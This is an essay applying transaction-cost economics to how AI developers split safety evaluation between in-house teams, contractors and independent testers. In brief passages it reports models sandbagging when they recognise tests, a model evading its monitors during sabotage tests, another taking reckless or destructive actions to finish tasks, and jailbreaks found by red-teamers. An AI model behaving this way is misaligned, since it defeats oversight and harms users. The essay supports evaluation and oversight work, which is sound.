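# When AI developers should keep safety evaluation in-house and when they should contract it out

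## What safety evaluation involves and who can carry it out

AI safety evaluation means testing a model, its safeguards or its developer's practices to learn what harm could result. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. A few developers train these, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A developer can assign the evaluation to its own employees, pay a contractor, or give access to an evaluator who does not depend on the developer for income. The large developers do all three, often for the same model, and there is no settled rule for dividing the work.

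Economists have studied which activities a firm should do itself and which it should buy since the 1930s. Their theory explains a good deal about safety evaluation, but it needs an addition because developers test for two purposes. They want to find faults they can repair, and they want to convince other people that their models are safe enough. A test that serves the first purpose well may do little for the second.

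### What developers test

In tests of dangerous capabilities, testers check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it could automate AI research. They want to know the most the model can do, so they often use a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, including harmful ones. Otherwise they could mistake a refusal for an inability.

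Alignment tests check whether a model pursues its intended goals. Their results are harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or deliberately underperform (known as sandbagging).

Developers also test their safeguards against misuse. One safeguard is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Another is classifiers, separate programs that read the traffic and block such requests. The usual test method is adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model or safeguard fail. A technique that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak.

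Finally, safety evaluation covers the company's own monitoring and security, which matter because employees use new models before the public does. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it encrypted the saved copies of the model, required the model to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and monitored all its work with software tools, with alarms that page people who can stop a job, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI also tested the monitors and found that Astra could sometimes evade them when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers similar topics, including the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the review before internal deployment. This work examines the company as much as the model, and nobody can do it through a public interface.

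### One release, from training to deployment

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model to a small number of vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5 and to the general public as Claude Fable 5, which has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and other areas. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two, the company ran most of the evaluations in-house and had outside evaluators test different versions of the model.

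Anthropic ran its chemical and biological tests on several snapshots of Mythos 5 taken during training, including a helpful-only version. In one trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model while three others had only the internet. In another exercise, six biologists each worked with a specialist in language models for 16 hours to design a defence for a crop against an engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist beat all three teams with a plant pathologist, which suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise. The consulting firm Deloitte ran a separate panel of biodefence specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but admitted that the judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

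Anthropic could no longer use its automated tests to determine whether Mythos 5 could automate AI research, because the model beat the company's thresholds for top human performance on all but one of them. The company relied mainly on the experience of its own staff, who had used the model daily and did not think it was close to replacing them. METR, a nonprofit that measures how far AI models can work on their own, tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a small amount of further information from Anthropic. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from the developer. Anthropic presented this as agreement with its own conclusion. The agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be,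 because METR relied partly on what Anthropic told it.

The safeguards against hacking had the widest range of testers. Anthropic built an automated attacker from an older model. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier public model. Anthropic and Gray Swan, which specialises in adversarial testing, ran a contest that paid people for the jailbreaks they found. The public part drew about 100,000 attempts, which produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one, meaning one that unlocks most or all of the forbidden tasks. Among the outside firms working with Anthropic, Trajectory Labs found a way to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser and needed five days to adapt it to the final safeguards. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task and failed. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body,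 had a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours and extended it to some multi-step attacks in about two more days. It was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

Differences in access may account for much of the gap between these results, so the results are not a sound basis for ranking the testers. Contestants in the bounty could not automate their attacks, and in its public part they attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, while UK AISI worked on the final launch version.

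To assess the alignment of Mythos 5, Anthropic reviewed its training data, ran automated audits of its behaviour, analysed its internal activity and monitored how it behaved when employees used it. UK AISI and Andon Labs, an outside testing company, also ran tests. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task, and the internal analysis indicated that it registered these actions as transgressions as it took them. Apart from the behavioural audits, nearly all of this work used material that only Anthropic held.

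Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its risk policy, then decided how the findings changed the company's view of risk. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as very low. It has since raised that rating to low. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

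### Who can do the work

Six arrangements are possible, and most of them appear in the history of Mythos 5. They differ in who pays, who owns the tests, who controls access to the model and who publishes the results. The table gives the usual terms, though individual agreements vary.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who owns the tests | Who controls access | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
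| Contractor | Developer | Developer or contractor, as the contract provides | Developer | Developer, or contractor with its approval |
| Independent evaluator | Donors and other funders | Evaluator | Developer | Evaluator, often after the developer's review |
| Embedded evaluator | Evaluator's own organisation or the developer | Evaluator, though the tests may run only on the developer's systems | Developer, which opens some internal systems, staff and documents | Evaluator, often after the developer removes confidential details |
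| Government institute | Taxpayers | Institute | Developer, unless a law provides otherwise | Institute, or developer quoting it |
| Rival developer | Rival | Rival | Developer, for unreleased models | Rival |

The embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company, is the newest of these, and a few organisations piloted it in 2026. Testing by rivals is rare, but OpenAI and Anthropic did it in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models and published what it found.

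The access column is nearly the same in every row. Where no law requires a developer to admit outsiders, the developer decides who sees an unreleased model, in which version and for how long, even if the evaluator is unpaid. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model in the same line, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

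OpenAI has published more than most developers about its terms for outside testing. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's work with outside assessors into three forms. In independent evaluations, outside teams apply their own methods to a question such as whether a model can plan laboratory work. OpenAI gave some of these teams early versions of GPT-5 without the usual safeguards, and let several read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. In methodology reviews, outsiders examine how OpenAI ran a test and its conclusions. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and score how much it helps.

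All assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI checks what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving it. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, never makes payment depend on the result, and reports that some decline to be paid. The contract excerpts it has released call the assessor a "Supplier" and treat the assessor's work product and the contract's terms as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI therefore uses "independent" to describe how the method is chosen, so a contractor that relies on OpenAI's fees for its income can still run an "independent" evaluation.

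The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers set up, sorts outside assessment by its function:

- Confirmation checks the developer's own work. An assessor may rerun a test, review its design, or examine whether the evidence supports the conclusion that the model is safe.
- Robustness puts the developer's claims to a different test, either with methods of the assessor's choosing or by adversarial testing.
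- Supplementation adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for instance virologists who help to design a test for internal use.

The Forum holds that all three complement internal testing and cannot replace it, because internal teams know their own systems best. Its members have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the history of Mythos 5 partly supports it, since much of the evidence there came from daily use and from examining the model's internals. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) argues that internal teams are also limited, because AI systems reach about a billion people in dozens of languages, and no internal team speaks all of those languages or has the knowledge of every doctor and lawyer who might notice a flaw.

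### Repair and assurance

Both arguments concern how to find faults, but testing can also provide assurance, which is evidence meant to let outsiders rely on a developer's safety claims. These outsiders may be customers, governments, or people who never use the model but would suffer if it caused a disaster.

Safety evaluation can help a developer fix a model without giving the public independent evidence that the fix worked. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it said that it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious jailbreak for hacking, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). UK AISI could not properly test that final version. If OpenAI's account is right, the process found and removed a fault, but the public had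 only OpenAI's word for this. It made little difference that the red-teamers came from outside the company, because OpenAI had organised their work and reported their results.

The same distinction applies to the Forum's functions. Supplementation is almost entirely for repair. Confirmation can correct a developer's mistakes, but much of its value is that it lets other people trust work they cannot inspect. Robustness testing serves both purposes, which may be why developers and their critics so often misunderstand each other about it. For example, UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 showed Anthropic a problem to fix and also gave everyone else a reason for caution.

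Buck Shlegeris, of the research group Redwood Research, also divides outside assessment into generating facts, such as by running a hacking test, and analysing evidence, such as by judging whether a developer's whole case for safety holds up. He doubts that the same organisation needs to do both. He suspects that outsiders should generate only a small part of the facts that bear on risk and that the company should report the rest. This would avoid a great deal of duplicated work, but the analyst would depend on the company's honesty and thoroughness, so somebody would still have to check a sample of the facts.

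### Coase's question

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if, in a well-working market, an entrepreneur could buy each task from whoever offers it most cheaply. He answered that using a market has a cost, because the buyer has to find out prices and negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. Economists now call these transaction costs, and include the costs of enforcing a contract and adapting it when circumstances change. An employer avoids many of them by hiring people who agree, within limits, to do whatever work comes up. But running a firm also has costs, and managers make more mistakes as they take on more. In Coase's account, a firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out through the market or in another firm.

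Much of current practice fits this account. Before an outside team can start, the developer must negotiate confidentiality, arrange secure access and explain what it has already tried, none of which its own staff need. It may have to repeat some of this for the next model. But few developers have year-round work for a specialist in every possible danger, and the Forum gives this as a reason for hiring experts when needed. OpenAI weighed similar considerations for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. To learn how dangerous a malicious user could make it, OpenAI had to do large-scale retraining to make the model harmful, and few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment and skill for that. OpenAI ran the experiments itself, asked outsiders to review the methods, and changed the final procedure in response to their comments.

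In his comparison, Coase assumes that the firm wants the same product whoever makes it. This is roughly true for repair, because a jailbreak is equally useful to the developer whether an employee or a stranger found it, and the developer can confirm it by running it again. For assurance, the value of the product depends partly on who did the testing. A government official who reads that a model is safe usually cannot repeat the test, and so has to ask what the tester knew and what they stood to lose by reporting bad news. The official also has no part in negotiating the arrangement. The developer chooses it and bears its costs, while other people bear much of the harm if the result is wrong, so the arrangement that is cheapest for the developer may leave those people with very little to rely on.

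Contracting out every test would not solve this, because an outside evaluator who sees too little cannot give much assurance either. METR had no employees at Anthropic to protect and no fee to lose, but it still could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities.

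## Asset specificity: tests that serve one developer and tests that serve many

Coase established that buying from others has a cost, but he did not say which purchases cost the most, so anyone could explain any arrangement afterwards by supposing that the alternative would have cost more. The economist Oliver Williamson made the theory testable by predicting that firms would buy what a supplier can make for many customers, and make for themselves what requires investments of little use to anyone else.

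The asset specificity of a safety test depends on how much of its value would be lost if the developer that ordered it ended the contract. A set of questions about dangerous viruses would keep nearly all its value, because the evaluator can ask every other model the same questions. A test of the alarms on one company's internal systems would lose almost all of its value.

### Williamson's argument

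In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), Williamson begins with bounded rationality. People try to act rationally, but their foresight and attention are limited, so they cannot write a complex contract that covers every case. He then adds opportunism. He thinks most people do what they said they would most of the time, but when something unforeseen happens and the stakes are high, some will depart from the spirit of the agreement, and going to court is expensive.

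These two premises alone give a firm little reason to do its own work. If a caterer behaves badly, the firm can hire another. That changes with asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value outside one relationship. Once a supplier has invested in serving one customer, it cannot easily sell the same work elsewhere, and other suppliers cannot match it without investing too.

Many bidders compete before the investment, but afterwards one buyer faces one seller. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation". In a profile by the bank UBS, his fellow laureate Oliver Hart explains it with the example of a coal mine. Any of a country's power companies could build a plant beside the mine, so they compete at first. Once one has built there, the mine and the plant must deal mainly with each other.

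The transformation can also happen slowly, as people learn on the job. An evaluator might beat five rivals for its first contract, then learn the developer's tools so well over three model releases that nobody else can seriously bid to test the fourth.

If circumstances then change, the two companies have to renegotiate, and each may try to gain at the other's expense. Inside a single firm, a manager can order the change, but incentives are weaker because a salaried employee gains less from good work than a business that keeps its profits. Williamson therefore expects firms to buy standard goods, to make highly specific goods themselves when those goods are subject to serious surprises, and to use long-term contracts with safeguards for some of the cases in between.

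He distinguishes six kinds of specificity, and all of them can arise in AI evaluation.

| Kind | What makes the asset specific | Example in safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Its location beside the partner | A test rig inside a developer's secure facility, for a model whose weights may not leave |
| Physical | A design that fits one partner's product | Software that connects a test to one developer's internal systems |
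| Human | Skills that are useful with one partner | Familiarity with one developer's tools, earlier tests and models |
| Dedicated | Capacity that the supplier added for one customer | Extra staff and computing power for one developer's orders |
| Brand | A reputation that depends on one partner | An evaluator's name as the regular tester of one developer's models |
| Temporal | Its availability at a particular moment | A team that is ready in the few days before a release |

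Dedicated assets are the least obvious of these, because the people and machines could serve other customers if there were any. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up a full evaluation practice. Any staff Accenture hires solely for Anthropic's work would be a dedicated asset until other developers became customers.

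### What firms in other industries do

The best-known early test of the theory is Monteverde and Teece's *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry* (1982). They examined which car components General Motors and Ford made themselves and which they bought. With a probit model, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, they estimated how this choice varied with the engineering effort that went into the design, which they used as a measure of the know-how someone had to acquire. The carmakers were more likely to make a component themselves if it had taken more engineering effort or if it was specific to one company.

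Monteverde and Teece explain that a supplier who helps to develop a part learns a great deal at the carmaker's expense. The carmaker cannot hand this know-how to another supplier "like a book of blueprints", so the first supplier gains an advantage it can exploit. An outside evaluator who designs a test around a model still in training could gain a similar advantage. But in the conclusion reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers* (2022), Monteverde and Teece remark that this danger seemed to be absent in Japan. Carmakers there made less in-house and cooperated closely with their suppliers, which suggests that a long relationship can sometimes substitute for ownership.

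Scott Masten's 1984 study of the aerospace industry used the same statistical method. He recorded whether each part was highly specialised and whether the firm classed it as complex, and found that each trait made in-house production more likely. He also tested the two traits in combination, which the theory depends on. A firm can safely buy a specialised bolt if a drawing specifies everything about it, but buying a specialised part is risky when the contract cannot describe it fully. In their survey of the evidence, *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (2007), Lafontaine and Slade report that the few studies of such combinations support the theory.

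Their survey covers dozens of studies, and they call the weight of the evidence on transaction costs "overwhelming". Six of the seven studies they list on human specificity found significantly more in-house work where specialised skill or knowledge mattered more. All four studies of temporal specificity, which cover naval shipyards, ocean shipping and trucking, also found more in-house work where timing mattered more. The results for site specificity were inconclusive.

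The survey also gives reasons for caution. Researchers usually measured specificity by asking managers about it, and a measure such as engineering effort may reflect a part's complexity as much as special know-how. A hidden factor may also influence both the firm's choice and the measured trait. Specificity is also only one of the factors that matter. When Walker and Weber studied make-or-buy decisions in a division of an American car company, the strongest predictor was whether the company or its supplier could produce the component more cheaply.

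None of this research shows how firms should divide up safety testing. The closest case in the survey is Pierre Azoulay's 2004 study of clinical trials. He found that drug companies outsource trials that mainly involve collecting data and keep those that also require producing new knowledge. By analogy, a developer might pay an outsider to run a standard benchmark and investigate a model's strange behaviour itself. Azoulay's explanation, though, is about incentives. A contractor strongly rewarded for collecting data may neglect producing new knowledge.

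Another difference is that a carmaker has to deal with the consequences of buying a bad component, so its choices are some evidence of which arrangement works. A developer's choice of evaluator is weaker evidence, since other people bear much of the harm from a missed danger. Lafontaine and Slade conclude that consumers mostly benefit when firms choose to integrate, but their evidence is about prices and service in ordinary markets. It is a reasonable guide to the cost of arranging a test, but it is little help in judging whether outsiders should believe the result.

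### A worked example

Suppose that four developers each need a test suite, and that it costs 12 units to build one from nothing. An outside evaluator can build the reusable part once and divide its cost among the four, but has to build the rest separately for each. Dealing with the outsider costs each developer another 4 units, which covers negotiation, secure access and explanations. The numbers are invented. With F for the cost of the suite, g for the reusable share, n for the number of developers and t for the cost of dealing with the outsider:

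- Making the suite costs F.
- Buying it costs gF/n + (1 − g)F + t.
- Before the cost of dealing with the outsider, buying therefore saves gF(1 − 1/n).

If the whole suite is reusable, g is 1 and the saving is 12 × 3/4 = 9. This exceeds the 4 units of dealing costs, so the developer should buy the suite, paying 7 in total instead of 12. If only a quarter is reusable, the saving is 2.25. Buying would then cost 13.75, so the developer should make the suite itself. The two options cost the same when g is 4/9, or about 0.44.

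The savings also depend on the number of developers. With only two, even a completely reusable suite saves 6, and the break-even share rises to two-thirds. Few companies train frontier models, so evaluators cannot spread their costs as widely as a firm that tests ordinary software.

The example leaves out factors that could change the answer. If Williamson is right, t rises as g falls, because a more specific test makes the two sides more dependent on each other. The evaluator may also keep some of the saving as profit. On the other hand, it may be better at the work, the kind of difference Walker and Weber found so important. If a specialist could build the suite for 8 instead of 12, buying would cost 10.5 even if only a quarter of the suite was reusable, and the developer should buy.

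### Four kinds of test

**Biology tests** are largely reusable because the diseases and laboratory methods are the same whichever company trained the model. So is most of the work of writing questions, recruiting specialists and handling hazardous information safely. If g is 0.8, buying saves 7.2, well above the dealing cost of 4. Yet Anthropic did most of its biology testing of Mythos 5 itself, possibly because it tested several snapshots during training, including a version without safeguards. An outsider would have needed repeated access to very sensitive material. Providing that access would raise t considerably and cost more than sharing the questions and specialists.

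**Cyber ranges**, simulated networks that a model tries to break into, are also good candidates for sharing, especially as they become more expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Canal says his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws at $75,000 each would cost one developer $750,000, but four developers sharing them would pay $187,500 each. Sharing is risky, though, because a leak would ruin the test and could help real attackers.

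Testing a developer's safeguards against hacking is more specific to that developer than testing its model's hacking skill, because testers have to adapt their attacks to each company's safeguards. A developer could sensibly buy the cyber range for the skill tests from a shared supplier and still have to pay for separate attacks on its own safeguards.

**Autonomy benchmarks**, such as METR's software tasks, are a closer call. An outsider can reuse the same tasks on every company's models and produce comparable results, which no developer can do alone. But each model needs its own setup to perform at its best, and the results are hard to interpret without information about how the developer's staff use the model. If g is 0.5, buying saves 4.5, barely more than it costs. Benchmarks also stop being useful, as Anthropic's automated tests of AI research had by the time of Mythos 5. Anthropic relied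 instead on staff experience, which is of no use for testing another developer's model. As the shared tasks become too easy, cost will therefore favour in-house evaluation, even though the public has good reason to want an outsider to do it.

Tests of internal monitoring are the clearest case for in-house evaluation. When OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could evade its monitors, it was testing software, permissions and alarms that no other company has in the same form. If g is 0.1, contracting out saves 0.9 units and costs 4, so the developer pays an extra 3.1 units to use an outsider. That is probably a waste if the goal is to find and repair faults, unless the outsider is much more skilled.

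For assurance, however, the extra 3.1 units buy an outside check, which the developer cannot supply itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside auditors should examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. These are among the most company-specific things to test. A developer that considers only its own costs will keep such work in-house, even when an outside check would be worth far more than 3.1 units to everyone else.

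Developers could also make the tests less specific. Williamson notes that a buyer can make a product more standard if it accepts some loss of performance. If developers recorded their models' internal activity in a common format, an evaluator could reuse much more of its work. Raising g from 0.1 to 0.5 would lift the saving from 0.9 to 4.5, enough to justify buying. But a standard test might miss a weakness peculiar to one company, so the developer would still need its own tests.

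### Short testing windows

Timing can make even a standard test specific. In the study of naval shipyards that Lafontaine and Slade cite, the yards were more likely to make a component themselves when it had to be available on time. A late part can hold up an entire ship, and another supplier is hard to find at the last minute. A developer has a similar reason to use its own staff for any test it requires before a release.

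Outside evaluators have complained for years about how little time they get. In April 2025, METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time with only simple supporting software, and that it expected more effort to produce better performance from the model. By July 2026, some testers told Axios that they had days where they had once had weeks. Researchers also often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. An evaluator who needs five days to adapt an attack, as Trajectory Labs did with Fable 5, may have no time left to use it.

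In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies and access models before deployment. Kalkar and colleagues discuss these promises but still list the time available as one reason to doubt such evaluations.

Unlike a shipyard, which cannot launch a ship without its engine, a developer can release a model without an outside test wherever no law requires one. Anthropic released Fable 5 while UK AISI was still testing it. A late supplier can impose large costs on a shipyard, but a late evaluator mostly loses the chance to influence the release. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because developers give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short testing windows to this.

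Evaluators can prepare for a short testing window by learning a developer's tools on an older model, building the connecting software in advance and keeping a team ready. But all of this preparation is specific to one developer, so it makes the evaluator more dependent on the company it tests.

Another solution is to move work out of the pre-release window. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine slow-changing matters, such as a company's governance, at regular intervals, and review faster-changing parts when there is a new release or a serious incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluator Apollo Research, argues for outside testing during training, because a misaligned model could do harm before the public has access to it, and a test just before release would come too late to prevent that. His proposal would also give evaluators more time, but it would require much deeper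 access, and more of that access would be to systems that exist in only one company.

### Scarce evaluators and cheap tests

Skilled evaluators are in short supply. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent problems in the field is how to expand auditing organisations quickly without losing quality. They suggest that several organisations combine their staff when none has all the necessary expertise.

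Expertise can be scarce without being specific to one developer. A virologist who understands language models is hard to find, but could work for any developer. This makes sharing attractive. If four developers each need such a person for three months a year, one outside evaluator can employ a single virologist, while four in-house teams would have to employ four or manage without. But if several developers plan releases for the same month, the shared expert cannot serve them all, and a developer with its own virologist has an advantage. Scarcity also makes Williamson's starting point, in which many suppliers compete before anyone invests, less applicable. If only two organisations can do a test, the developer and anyone who wants a second opinion have few alternatives from the beginning.

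If AI agents can write a tailored test suite in an afternoon, it matters much less whether anyone else can reuse it. Suppose the cost of building the suite in the example falls from 12 units to 3, while the cost of dealing with an outsider stays at 4. Even a completely reusable suite then saves only 2.25 units, so a developer that wants to find faults should build all its tests itself. But independent checks of company-specific systems also become easier to pay for. The suite of which only a quarter was reusable now costs about 6.4 units from an outsider, down from 13.75.

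It is less clear how far costs will fall, because code is only one part of a test. The evaluator still needs computing power, unpublished software flaws for the hardest hacking tests, and human experts to compare with the model. When Canal brought up the price of unpublished flaws with one frontier developer, the company replied that its model could look for new ones on the open internet. That might save money, but the model would be searching for weaknesses in software that people use. Experienced evaluators, who are already scarce, also have to check that an automatically written test measures the right thing. If the developer's own model wrote the test, an outsider has to check the model's work as well.

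## Hold-up: how control of the model shapes what evaluators will invest

Outside evaluators often must prepare for a test before they know what access they will get. Once an evaluator has adapted its tools to one developer's systems, the developer can cut the fee, shorten the testing time or offer a weaker version of the model. Economists call it hold-up when one party uses the other's sunk investment to extract better terms. An evaluator that expects this may never build the test, which can do more damage than the hold-up itself.

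### The printing press and the car bodies

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains hold-up with a printing press. The owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and the investment in it comes to $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. The only other interested publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut the payment to just over $3,500. The owner will probably accept, since this still covers the running costs and nobody else offers more. The paper calls the $2,000 a day at risk an appropriable quasi-rent, meaning the amount by which an asset's earnings from its present user exceed what the next-best user would pay.

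The owner can also hold up the publisher. If no other press is available at short notice, the owner can invent breakdowns or high maintenance costs and ask for more money. Even a clear contract gives limited protection, because lawsuits are slow and the threat of delay may be enough to win concessions. Klein and colleagues suggest this as one reason newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait for another printer, generally do not.

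Klein and colleagues' best-known example is from the car industry. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract with Fisher Body for closed car bodies, which required specialised stamping machines. General Motors promised to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher, which protected Fisher's investment in the machines. Fisher agreed to charge its costs plus 17.6%, which was supposed to protect General Motors from a monopoly price. Demand for closed bodies then rose sharply. In their account, General Motors came to think the price too high, Fisher refused to put its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants, and General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926 to end an intolerable relationship.

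Ronald Coase disagreed. In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000), he went through the court testimony and company papers and found no evidence of a hold-up. General Motors had owned 60% of Fisher Body since 1919, although the agreement left the Fisher brothers in charge of operations. By 1924 three of the brothers sat on General Motors' board, so a hold-up would have harmed a company they helped to run. The body plants that Fisher built from 1922 to 1925 were close to General Motors' plants. Klein (2009), in *Asset Specificity and Holdups*, accepts that the plants of 1922–24 were close, but replies that Fisher could use the threat of not building there in negotiations without carrying it out. *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006) sides with Coase and judges that the 1919 contract was adequate protection.

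The case is therefore poor evidence that hold-up causes mergers. But some of Coase's evidence supports a more modest version of the theory, which predicts that a supplier will be reluctant to pay for assets that mainly serve one customer. Alfred Sloan, General Motors' president, testified that the Fisher brothers were unwilling to put their capital into the new plants, which mainly served General Motors. General Motors solved the problem by paying for the plants itself. Executives of the two companies agreed at a meeting in 1922 that it should own such plants and lease them to Fisher.

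### Incomplete contracts

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, noticed that the earlier argument did not explain why a self-interested independent supplier would behave any better as an employee. It also did not explain what would stop firms from growing without limit if buying a supplier always reduced conflict.

Grossman and Hart start from the fact, which Williamson also stressed, that contracts are incomplete. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book and then wants a second print run that the contract does not mention. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart call this a residual right of control, and they define ownership as having such rights. Buying a supplier changes who decides what the contract left open, but it does not make anyone less selfish.

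Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), shows how this affects investment. In his example, the power plant beside the coal mine has a long-term contract with the mine that does not fully define how pure the coal must be. Ten years later, the mine can save money by supplying coal with more ash, which costs the plant more to burn. The mine's owner may be within its rights, and can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. A power company that foresees this may instead build at an equal distance from several mines, even if transport then costs more.

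If the power company buys the mine, it can safely build a plant there. But the mine's manager now needs the new owner's permission to try out improvements, and the owner can take part of the gain, so the manager has less reason to come up with them. A merger can therefore do more harm than good, because it encourages the buyer to invest but discourages the party that gives up ownership.

In Grossman and Hart's formal model, both sides invest first and bargain later, once they know which of the open questions matter. The bargain is always efficient, so the loss comes from earlier investments that one side was afraid to make. Hart adds that this applies only to investments a contract cannot specify. For example, a power company and a coal mine can agree in advance on the plant's location, with a payment to compensate for the risk, but they may be unable to make a similar agreement about how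 well the boiler suits that mine's coal.

### Why an evaluator might not build a useful test

Suppose a test suite tailored to one developer costs an outside evaluator 6 units to build and is worth 10 to that developer and 1 to anyone else. The evaluator and developer cannot agree on a binding price in advance, and the developer cannot build its own suite in time for the release.

- Once the suite exists, a deal creates 10 − 1 = 9 units more than the evaluator could get elsewhere.
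- If the two split this equally, the evaluator receives 1 + 4.5 = 5.5.
- This is less than the cost of 6, so the evaluator does not build the suite, although building it would have created 10 − 6 = 4 units of value.

If the suite is worth 4 elsewhere, a deal with the developer adds 6. The evaluator receives the 4 plus half of the added value, for a total of 7. This exceeds its cost of 6, so it builds the suite. In general, if a suite costs c and is worth v to the developer and s elsewhere, the evaluator receives (v + s)/2 and builds if s is at least 2c − v. That threshold is 2 here, so the evaluator does not need to be able to recover its whole cost from other customers.

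Contract terms can remove even a modest alternative. OpenAI's claim to confidentiality over an assessor's work product, for example, would make it hard for the assessor to reuse anything it built. Grossman and Hart regard an insurance company as equally integrated whether it calls its sales agents employees or independent contractors, as long as it owns the client lists and the other important assets. By that standard, an evaluator whose tests, data and computers all belong to the developer is close to an in-house team, whatever the contract calls it.

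### Who can hold up whom

The developer usually has the stronger position because it controls access to the model. An agreement may leave open which version the evaluator gets, what usage limits apply, and what happens if the release date moves. The developer then holds the residual right to decide, and it can also decline to invite the evaluator back.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the terms of access can vary. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal signals, and white-box access lets the evaluator examine all of its internals and retrain it. Evaluators may get no time before release or more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude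 Sonnet 4.5.

An evaluator that writes software to analyse a model's internal activity will waste most of that work if the developer grants only black-box access. If it expects a few days of black-box access, it will sensibly bring a standard test. Charnock and colleagues note that longer access periods allow evaluators to design tests for a particular model, which fits the theory. But an evaluator short of money or staff would also bring a standard test, so this is only weak evidence that fear of hold-up deters evaluators from investing in tailored tests.

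An evaluator can rarely threaten to delay a release the way a press owner can threaten to make a newspaper miss an edition, because most developers can release a model without outside approval. It does have some influence if the developer wants to quote it. METR, for instance, had to approve the final text of its summary on Mythos 5.2. Evaluators would gain much more influence if a law or a large customer required an evaluator's approval. An approved auditor could then raise its price a few days before a launch, when the developer had no time to find another.

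A developer can hold up unpaid evaluators such as METR by restricting access or objecting to what they want to publish, rather than by bargaining over price. These evaluators spend donors' money and their researchers' time to learn something and tell the public. Suppose a published finding is worth 10 units to the evaluator's mission, and the suite again costs 6 and is worth 1 if the evaluator can use it only on models already open to the public. The evaluator should build it only if the chance of getting both access and permission to publish is at least 5/9, or about 56%. If the suite is worth 4 on public models, a one-in-three chance is enough. A developer can therefore discourage unpaid evaluators by being unpredictable, even if it never refuses anyone unfairly.

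### Testers without an invitation

Developers also have power over people who test public models without permission. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. The terms of service often prohibited the research. A researcher who jailbroke ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to study a threat to national security risked losing their account and perhaps being sued. Someone who had spent months preparing tests for one of these models could suddenly be unable to use them, possibly because they had reported a serious flaw.

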